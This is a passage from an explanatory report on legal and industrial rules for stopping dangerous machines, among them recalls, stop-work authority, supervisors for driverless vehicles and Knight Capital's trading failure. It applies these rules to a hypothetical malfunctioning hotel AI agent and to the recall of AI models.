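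A recall was the only adequate measure, because new labels could not protect customers who bought cans already in the shops. The firm had to recall the sprays even though the authorities had at first thought milder steps sufficient. Cost mattered little, since the sprays brought in only 6 to 8 percent of the firm's turnover and customers' lives were at risk. The judges left open whether a firm might refuse a recall that threatened its survival when customers faced only minor harm.

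Each director ran one department, such as chemistry or sales, but all of them were responsible in a crisis affecting the whole company. None of them could order a recall alone, so the Federal Court corrected the Mainz judges, who had thought that each could have carried one out. Each director had a duty to do everything possible and reasonable to get the board to order a recall, and none of them had tried.

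The judges ruled that when a measure needs several people's cooperation, anyone who withholds their contribution helps to cause the failure to act, even if the others would have outvoted them. Otherwise every director could escape liability by pointing to the others. For the injuries after the meeting, the reasoning was simpler because the directors had unanimously decided against a recall. That made them joint perpetrators, each answerable for what all of them had failed to do.

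The ruling on votes is hard to reconcile with the court's general test, under which an omission causes harm only if the missing action would have prevented it. A single vote for a recall might not have prevented any harm. But applying the test to each vote separately would be worse, because a company could then make its managers immune by requiring several of them to approve every recall. If the agent's seller has a committee that decides when to disable a feature, a member who thinks the laundry control should be disabled has to propose that and argue for it. The judges did not decide what more a member must do after being outvoted.

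### Liability while the maker can still send updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Its recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, include AI systems among the products covered, whether these run on the customer's device or in the cloud (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, September 2024). A firm that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if another company trained the model.

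A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence for certain defects whose source is within the manufacturer's control, including those due to software, updates, connected digital services or the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control.

Suppose the agent read the dryer's signal correctly when the hotel bought the agent in January, but an update from the seller in June stopped it from doing so. The seller cannot defend itself by showing that the January version was sound. Suppose instead that the dryer's maker changed the signal in June, and the agent's seller could have sent an update but didn't. If the agent needed that update to remain safe, the seller can be liable for not sending it. The seller has a stronger defense if it sent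 the update and the hotel never installed it.

The directive makes a manufacturer liable for the consequences of inaction but does not require it to act. The recitals state that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. A manufacturer may leave a dangerous agent running and pay for the injuries, and the directive gives the baker no way to have the agent stopped. But the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured guest by showing that the host or the security firm should have stopped the agent, because a third party's omission does not lower its liability.

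Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work. A guest with burns could claim, and so could the baker if the fire destroyed his home above the shop. The baker could not claim for his ovens, nor could the hotel claim for its 4,000 towels. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection against injury with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this leaves with one of the politicians who want new legislation. For now, national law governs any claim for the ovens, and any claim for the towels depends mostly on the hotel's contracts.

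Many member states will miss the 9 December deadline for putting the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an October press release. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot sue a company under a directive that their country has not put into law.

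### A recall that stops nothing

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, had investigated crashes for more than two years and concluded that the feature's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall.

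Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update, so no car had to go back to a garage. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could use Autosteer both before and after the update. In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had crashed too. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

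A legal recall can therefore be a correction to a product that never stops running. This is sensible when the correction works and stopping the product would do more harm. But a maker that can send a correction to every customer can often disable the feature remotely too. The leather spray judgment gives a reason to disable it when the correction isn't ready, because the judges rejected a milder measure that left existing customers in danger. If the agent's seller needs two weeks to repair the laundry control, it should probably disable that control tonight and leave the agent's other functions running.

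### Hosted models, licensed models and downloadable weights

These rules differ, but under all of them a maker's continuing ability to influence its product matters more than the date of sale. The longer a maker keeps that control, the longer it may have to use it or pay for the harm if it doesn't. AI developers keep very different amounts of control, depending on how they release a model.

**A hosted model** runs on servers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests. The developer can correct it, restrict one customer or withdraw it from everybody, whereas a maker of leather spray cannot itself remove the cans it has sold from customers' homes. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access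 in stages by 1 July.

The developer of a hosted model might not be able to describe its failure as an omission. In the leather spray case, the court treated the harm from cans sold after the meeting as caused by action. A developer that keeps answering an agent's requests after learning that the answers are dangerous arguably resembles a firm that keeps selling cans. No court appears to have decided the point, and the developer could reply that it merely left a service on. The comparison also requires that the developer know about the danger, and it may see only the text of a request, with no sign that a dryer is attached.

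**A model licensed to another firm** may run on that firm's servers, where the developer cannot switch it off. The developer can usually still send a corrected version, warn the licensee and use any contractual right to suspend the licence. The developer is in much the same position as the spray manufacturer, which depended on dealers to take the cans off their shelves. If the licensee substantially modifies the model without the developer's consent and then sells it, the directive treats the licensee as a manufacturer. The original developer can still be liable for a defect that was in the model before the modification.

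Recall is hardest with **downloadable weights**, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anybody with a copy and suitable computers can run the model, alter it or pass it on. The developer can take the files off its website, publish a warning, release a safer version and ask the sites that distribute copies to remove them. It cannot delete copies on other people's computers, and often does not know who has them. A warning under section 10 may fail because the developer cannot identify those people, though a public notice would reach some users.

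German law requires only what a person can do, so the developer's duty would be limited to those few steps. It would also be harder to prove that an omission caused harm. The judges in the leather spray case asked whether a recall would have reached the dealer in time and whether the dealer would have obeyed it. An anonymous user who wants to keep the model would probably not obey a recall.

A developer therefore escapes liability only partly by giving up control. Weights do not change after release unless somebody alters them, so a fault that users discover in the second year was usually there on the first day, and the developer could not then argue that it arose later. But the Product Liability Directive allows a defence, which member states may exclude, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time. For a hosted model, that time includes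 the whole period of the developer's control, so the developer has to keep up with the research. For downloaded weights, it may end at release, unless a court finds that the ability to publish a new version amounts to continuing control.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company does not qualify merely by charging nothing, since a free product can still be part of its business. A firm that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. If the hotel's agent runs on a free model that a university released, the agent's seller is also liable for the model's defects.

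A developer cannot recall downloaded weights, so it has to take most of its precautions before release, while it can still withhold them. After that, only the people and firms running a copy can halt it. Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. Whoever pays, the business can shut down its agent and the cloud host can shut down the server, but the developer can only ask them to.

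## Choosing who may stop and who must: rules from industry

Courts usually decide who should have stopped a machine after it has hurt somebody, but regulators of escalators, refineries, oil platforms and railways have had to decide in advance. Their answers differ widely, mostly because the hazards differ. The law can let whoever is nearby stop a machine if anyone can see the danger and stopping is safe, but it has to leave the stop to people who know how to do it when a mistake could blow up a refinery.

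### Anyone may stop an escalator

People need no training to see that an escalator has caught somebody's clothes, and stopping it usually makes everyone on it safer. Transit operators therefore let the public press the red stop button, though riders are not obliged to.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

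Indifference is only part of the explanation. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey wanted to help but did not press the button. They may not have noticed it, or may have thought only staff could use it.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to press the button in an emergency. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and somebody stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the button and that she injured her hand. The campaign may have helped, but a single incident can't prove it, and this time the person who stopped the escalator was riding it. Having somebody on duty may matter as much as publicity.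 WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes an accident in Washington in which a person with a pushcart fell backwards and the station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds later.

Publicizing stop buttons also invites misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. London's railway byelaws instead allow anyone to stop an escalator in an emergency and impose fines for doing so without good reason.

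When anyone can press a stop button, it is hard to establish afterwards who was at fault. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), Maryland's highest court refused to presume that a department store had been careless when its escalator stopped suddenly and a customer fell, because any passer-by could have pressed the button. It is at least as hard to blame one rider among many for failing to press it.

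### Why an abrupt stop can injure

Escalator engineers distinguish two kinds of stop. In Washington's system, a "glide stop" for ordinary use slows the steps to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders keep their balance. The emergency button stops the steps at once, which can throw people forward. That risk is justified when someone is being strangled, but not when someone has only dropped a glove.

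The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately. The machine may then coast, so a heavy saw blade can go on spinning for some time.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. The saw's motor can brake the blade before it switches off.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on. A robot arm can hold a heavy part in mid-air while somebody clears the way.

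An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power might start moving again. The designer chooses between them based on whether the machine is more dangerous if it loses power instantly or if it runs for another second or two, so the person who presses the button doesn't have to know the category. In a large chemical plant, the designer can't settle the whole question in advance, so somebody has to understand the state of the plant before stopping it.

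### A qualified operator must shut down a plant

A refinery holds flammable material at high temperature and pressure, often in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, the accidents a shutdown is meant to prevent. Operators must therefore shut the plant down in a set order.

OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) covers US sites that hold more than specified quantities of dangerous chemicals. The employer must write down the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators, so the operator on duty knows in advance when they must stop the plant. The employer must also record safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, explain what happens if the process goes beyond them, and set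 out how to restart. Operators need refresher training at least every three years, and the employer must certify every year that the procedures are up to date.

Operators also have automatic safety systems, in which sensors can detect when pressure crosses a limit and trigger valves that bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers commonly design these systems so that a loss of power has the same effect. But they can fail too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. The investigators found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

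Even a qualified operator may not recognise an emergency. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms sounded at 2:51 one morning in November 2014. People in the control room had the authority and the duty to act, but they blamed a familiar problem, water collecting in the pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

The workers who recognise a danger are sometimes not in charge. Federal law lets an employee refuse a task that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), but refusing a task doesn't stop the plant. Chevron went further with a company-wide policy that gave every individual the responsibility and authority to stop unsafe work.

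On 6 August 2012 a pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The unit kept running while workers removed insulation from the pipe, until it ruptured and caused a major fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that several people present had been uneasy and some had recommended a shutdown, but none formally used their authority to stop the work. One employee gave his opinion and walked away, leaving the decision to the head operator. Another suggested stopping to reconsider, but a manager replied that this was an emergency and the job had to be done immediately. That employee dropped the argument because he did not want "any flack for stopping the job myself".

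Workers at the same refinery had successfully used the policy to stop work when protective equipment was missing or the weather was bad. The Board thinks it works less well for shutting down a whole unit, because one person then has to oppose a group under pressure, and the shutdown is very costly for the company. It cites a 2010 study in which 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, stepped in on only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted that they could stop the work.

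The Board recommended that refineries decide in advance which kinds of leak require a shutdown. The people at the scene would then only have to judge whether a leak met the criteria, instead of weighing the whole risk during an emergency. Chevron has since written such a protocol. This should help, but experience in aviation suggests that a written rule isn't enough. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach to the runway is unstable, yet Perez cites research showing that they do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

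California rewrote its refinery rule after the Richmond fire. Under the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend a partial or complete shutdown of a unit to the operator in charge of it, who may order the shutdown. The employer must keep a record of every such recommendation and shutdown.

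The Chemical Safety Board wanted workers to be able to stop any work that seemed unsafe until the employer resolved the problem or the regulator stepped in. California adopted a weaker rule that lets workers recommend a shutdown. Caution is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know the state of the unit could cause an accident by stopping it. But the compromise alone would not have stopped the work at Richmond, where workers did recommend a shutdown. Its main advantage is probably the written record, because an operator who ignores a recommendation knows that an investigator may read it later.

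Regulators still disagree about how much power workers should have to stop work. California's proposed changes to its refinery rule, set out in the Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), would leave the stop-work provisions unchanged. The federal Environmental Protection Agency proposed in February 2026 to rescind the stop-work provisions it had added to its chemical-accident rule in 2024. Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* singles out that part of the proposal because the provisions let frontline workers halt operations when they saw an imminent hazard.

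### Everyone may stop work offshore, and one person decides when it resumes

On an offshore oil rig, a deckhand may be the first to see that something is about to go wrong, but stopping carelessly can be dangerous, and several companies may be working on the same rig. US offshore rules adopted in 2013 therefore separate the power to call for a stop from the power to let work resume.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires that everyone on the facility, including contractors' staff, have "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work when there is an imminent danger. Such a danger is one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The word "responsibility" suggests that a worker who sees such a danger is supposed to stop the work, whereas a rider beside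 an escalator is only allowed to stop it.

Anyone who receives an instruction to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the work must then make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, so a deckhand can trigger a stop without knowing how to carry one out. Offshore, people debate whether the danger was real after the work has stopped, whereas the California rule lets an operator consider an employee's recommendation while the unit keeps running.

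The person who holds ultimate work authority settles any dispute and makes the final decisions about activities on the facility. Work may resume only when that person determines that there is no imminent danger, and the decision must be documented in writing. In an emergency, the same person may take whatever action they judge most effective. The operator must make sure that everyone knows at all times who holds this authority, including when it passes to somebody else. If several facilities are attached or working close together on one operation, one person must hold this authority for all of them.

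The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which killed eleven workers, shows why regulators insisted on naming one person to be in charge. One man commanded the rig while it was connected to the well, but another was supposed to take over in an emergency. Coast Guard investigators concluded that this divided command might have affected the decision to disconnect the rig.

The rules require employers to train every newcomer in stopping work, to discuss it at safety meetings and to mention it in the written analysis that precedes each job, but they can't make a nervous worker speak up. The 39 percent figure predates these rules, so it can't show whether they have worked. But the Chevron workers already had the same authority on paper, which is a reason not to rely on that authority alone.

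### A railway stop has to reach the next train

A train that stops unexpectedly may avoid a danger ahead but could then be hit by the train behind. People who can't see the danger therefore have to be told about the stop. Railways have dealt with this by giving many people authority to send a stop signal and telling everyone who receives one exactly what to do.

Perez describes how London's Metropolitan Railway protected broken-down trains in 1898. The guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and fix small explosive charges called detonators to the rail. The wheels of the next train would set them off. A driver who heard the bang had to stop and then go forward cautiously. He had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal, so a breakdown in communication made him more careful.

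Engine-drivers, gatekeepers and the men who signalled in fog had to carry detonators on duty, as guards did, since any of them might be first to find an obstruction. As trains became faster, guards could no longer walk back far enough in time. Crews now usually warn the signaller by radio or telephone. They can also clip a wire across the rails, which makes the signalling system treat that stretch of line as occupied and turns the signals behind it to danger.

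Passengers have less authority than staff. An act of 1868 gave them a way to alert the crew but not to stop the train, and modern alarms partly keep that limit. If a passenger pulls the alarm while the train is at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the driver may continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely, because stopping in a tunnel during a fire in one carriage could trap everyone on board.

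However, a passenger who pulls an alarm and sees no response doesn't know that the driver has a sensible plan. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, but nothing seemed to happen and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen passengers, including children, climbed out between carriages onto the track. Ten years later, at Clapham Common, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train that was partly in a tunnel. In both cases the alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers it had been received.

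Railways also have to deal with false alarms. The English operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 deliberate misuses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Letting the driver decide where to stop after a passenger raises the alarm limits the harm a prankster can do, but it also makes passengers depend on a driver who may be busy with something else.

### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept pumping

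Oil platforms can form a network too. Piper Alpha, in the North Sea, belonged to a group led by the American company Occidental. Undersea pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. All three sent their oil to a terminal on the Orkney island of Flotta, and the oil from Claymore and Tartan joined Piper's at a junction on the way.

On the night of 6 July 1988, a leak on the Piper Alpha platform caught fire and exploded. Two connected platforms, Claymore and Tartan, went on pumping oil. This kept up the pressure in the shared pipeline, which could feed the fire on Piper. Then the gas lines burst one after another. Flames rose about 200 metres, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, and 61 of the 226 people on board survived. Two rescuers also died.

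The first explosions cut off communications between the platforms, so no one on Piper could tell the managers of Claymore and Tartan how bad the fire was or ask them to stop, which delayed the shutdown on both platforms. In the usual account, Claymore's manager kept pumping because he had no permission from Occidental's control centre on shore to shut down, while Tartan's manager was following a superior's instructions. But BTW Media says the operators of the connected platforms controlled production and shutdown on their own installations. If so, the managers probably lacked confidence in using their authority more than the authority itself, especially as a shutdown would have been very expensive.

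Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had the strong impression that senior staff on Claymore and Tartan had not been prepared for an emergency of this kind. A manager who had never practised for a fire on another platform had to work out during the fire whether it was his job to stop. The railway rule of 1898 dealt with the same problem by making silence a reason to stop, but on Claymore and Tartan, losing contact with Piper did not count as one.

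It is less clear how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. An anonymous engineering summary on the blog moonmetrix concludes that reducing the pressure in the gas lines sooner would almost certainly not have prevented the disaster, because the other platforms could not have burned off enough gas in time. But closing the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. The managers' delay was therefore a real failure, though the gas lines might have burst even if the managers had acted at once.

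The government accepted all 106 recommendations in Cullen's report of November 1990. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator. Operators have since had to submit a "safety case" for each installation, a written argument that they have identified and controlled the major hazards. Cullen also wanted operators to choose platform managers partly for their ability to command in an emergency, and to test that ability in exercises.

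BTW Media also concludes that connected platforms need explicit, rehearsed rules for responding to a major accident on a neighbouring platform. The US requirement for a single person with ultimate work authority might not have been enough, because it applies to facilities that are attached or working close together on one operation. Claymore and Tartan were miles from Piper and had their own managers. Those managers needed to know in advance that a serious fire on Piper, or a loss of contact with it, was reason enough to stop.

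### A stopped train can start again

 On Claymore and Tartan, people failed to stop something. At Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec, the train had already stopped.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles above Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed.

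The firefighters were right to switch off the burning engine, but it had been supplying the air brakes that held the train, and no other locomotive was running to replace it. The pressure leaked away, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The train had stood still all evening but was not safe. Canada's transport ministry responded with rules about what people must do after stopping a train. Railways had to protect the cabs of unattended locomotives from intruders and remove the reversers, the handles that set the direction of travel. They could no longer leave a locomotive unattended on a main track if it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. American regulators issued a similar emergency order.

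A rule that names the person who must stop a machine also has to name someone who will secure it and check that it stays secure. At Lac-Mégantic, the engineer knew how he had left the brakes and the firefighters knew they had shut down the engine, but someone needed to consider both facts together before everyone left.

### The four models compared

The table shows who may stop the process and who must under each model. "Must" refers to what the job or the safety rules require, which may differ from what a court would require after an accident.

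| Model | Who may stop | Who must stop | On what evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | Staff on duty, but no member of the public | A danger that anyone can see | Bystanders don't use the button, or somebody presses it without cause |
| Process plant | The qualified operator in charge; in California, any employee may recommend a shutdown | Qualified operators to whom the employer has assigned the task | Written conditions and instrument readings | Operators misread the alarms, or workers who see the danger defer to them |
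| Offshore facility | Everyone on board, with one person deciding when work resumes | Everyone who sees an imminent danger; the person in charge of the work makes sure that it stops safely | A reasonable expectation of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | Workers stay silent under pressure, or nobody is sure who is in command |
| Railway | Drivers, signallers and other staff; passengers can raise an alarm | Drivers who receive a stop signal, and crew who must warn the trains behind | Signals and messages whose meaning the rulebook fixes | A message doesn't get through, nobody answers it, or nobody secures the stopped train |

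## Naming a human supervisor for a system that runs itself

Refinery operators and train drivers work on site with the machines they control. But a driverless bus may carry nobody who can drive, and a trading program sends orders faster than anyone can read them. Some legislators have still wanted a particular person or firm to be able to stop such systems, and their rules are the closest models so far for supervising an AI agent.

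### Germany's technical supervisor

Since July 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads in areas the authorities have approved. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) calls this the first national framework for vehicles this automated. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor. Section 1d of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, as amended; Gesetze im Internet) defines this supervisor as a natural person, not a company, who can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and approve manoeuvres.

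Section 1f lists the supervisor's duties. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor must assess the manoeuvre and approve it if it is safe. If the vehicle signals that it needs deactivating, the supervisor must deactivate it without delay. The supervisor must also assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition, and contact the passengers at once if the vehicle has made an emergency stop.

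The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that the supervisor does not replace the driver but must have equipment that makes the vehicle's alerts noticeable. Sections 1d to 1f do not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

The duty to halt therefore depends largely on the vehicle's own alerts. Under the Act, the driver of a less automated car may look away from the road, but must take over when the car requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the automation is no longer suitable. The supervisor's list does not mention obvious circumstances, presumably because someone who isn't watching cannot be expected to notice them. A court might still find a supervisor careless for ignoring a danger they happened to see.

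Relying on alerts would not have helped the hotel, because its agent's program had detected no fault in itself. German law tries to prevent this problem before a vehicle goes on the road. The manufacturer must build a vehicle that detects its own limits, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve it. A hotel that buys an agent usually has only the seller's assurance that the agent can detect its limits.

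The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the implementing ordinance, sets out who may supervise. Supervisors need a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and no more than three penalty points. Supervisors may use helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or motor vehicles. The helpers must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns, a kind of practice that the managers of Claymore and Tartan lacked.

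The vehicle's keeper, usually the firm that operates it, must appoint the supervisor and supply suitable rooms and computer systems. If the keeper can no longer guarantee that somebody can deactivate the vehicle, the authority must revoke the permit for its operating area. A keeper whose supervisor lacked the access needed to deactivate the vehicle, as the hotel's security firm lacked a password, would have to take the vehicle off the road.

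### Stopping without the supervisor, and starting again

The Act also requires a German driverless vehicle to be able to stop by itself. When it reaches the limits of what it can handle, develops a serious fault or loses its radio link, it must enter a "minimal-risk condition", which means standing still in the safest place available with its hazard lights on. Passengers can trigger this too. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must stop instead of carrying it out. The railway rule of 1898 also made loss of contact a reason to stop.

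After the vehicle stops, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result, before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, a human must drive the vehicle until it is repaired. If the vehicle has stopped somewhere dangerous, the supervisor must instead get it off the road immediately and investigate afterwards using the stored driving data.

These rules have had little testing in practice. The German parliament's research service found in May that manufacturers had not yet introduced such vehicles in significant numbers, though many cities were running trials (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). The law is stricter during trials and requires a supervisor to be on site and monitor the vehicle constantly. Germany thus relies most on human attention while the technology is unproven, then on the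 vehicle's own fallback once the authorities have approved it.

### Britain puts a firm in charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the main responsibility to companies. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes this entity as responsible for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that can travel with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, using such a vehicle without one is an offence, and regulations will make the operator responsible for detecting and resolving problems during the journey, such as breakdowns.

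Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person in the driving seat who is not driving. While the automation is on, this person is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. They must still be fit to take over, and remain responsible for things like insurance. If the person has to take over driving, the vehicle issues a "transition demand", which must be noticeable and leave enough time to take control. The immunity generally ends when that time runs out, but the vehicle must be able to deal safely with a person who fails to respond.

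The British approach makes it harder for a company to blame the person in the seat, since the company designs the alert and decides how much time that person has to respond. But a licence held by a firm doesn't specify which employee must stop the vehicle, so an operator will need to name someone on each shift or risk the confusion that kept the platforms around Piper Alpha pumping. Germany avoids part of this problem by naming a person while still requiring the keeper to ensure the work is done.

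The British scheme is not yet fully in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that the part on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May. In 2025, the government postponed its target for full implementation of the Act from 2026 to late 2027, according to the encyclopedia article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The full system of authorised entities, licensed operators and immune users therefore remains untested.

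### Machines that may not run unsupervised

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines such as driverless forklifts and farm robots. Where relevant, these must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance. The person's remote control is limited to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position. The function may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through equipment such as cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working.

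The regulation also requires that the supervisor get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and warnings of dangerous situations that are present or imminent. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. A similar rule would have stopped the hotel's agent from making purchases whenever nobody was logged in to supervise it.

However, this is product law, so its duties fall on the manufacturer, who can provide a working screen but can't ensure that anyone watches it. An employer who gives one tired worker twenty screens may still be using a machine that meets every requirement. The choice of supervisor and the number of machines each person can manage are matters for workplace law and the employer.

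### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In financial markets, a program can do serious damage before a supervisor understands the first alert. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, has required US brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to have controls and supervisory procedures designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset capital limits. The rule makes the firm responsible and requires its chief executive to certify the controls every year, but it does not name a person who must stop a faulty program.

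Knight Capital, a large broker in New Jersey, was subject to this rule when its trading system failed on 1 August 2012. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order by which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled the case. Knight's system divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function, unused for years, and a marker on the new orders switched it on.

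At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error, "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. The first email came an hour and a half before trading began, so somebody who understood it could have prevented the whole loss.

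When the market opened at 9:30, the seven correct servers handled their orders properly, but the eighth kept sending small orders without registering that they had already filled the customer's order. Another part of Knight's system recorded this but did not pass it on. The hotel's repeated towel orders had much the same cause.

Over the next 45 minutes, Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They had no written procedure for such an incident. Guessing that the new code was the cause, they removed it from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because those servers then started running the old function too. The screen employees used to watch Knight's positions gave no automatic warnings, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did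 not stop new orders.

By about 10:15, when Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

The technicians' mistake was to insist on finding the cause before stopping the system. The directors in the leather spray case had made the same mistake, and at Knight even a few minutes' delay was ruinous. This is easier to see in hindsight. Disconnecting a large broker from the market is also expensive, and an employee who did it over a minor fault might have had to justify it to an angry boss. A written rule, such as one requiring them to disconnect first if positions passed a certain size, would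 have spared the technicians that decision.

The SEC treated the lack of such safeguards as Knight's offence. The firm agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost, and to hire an independent consultant. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

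### Kill functions in European markets

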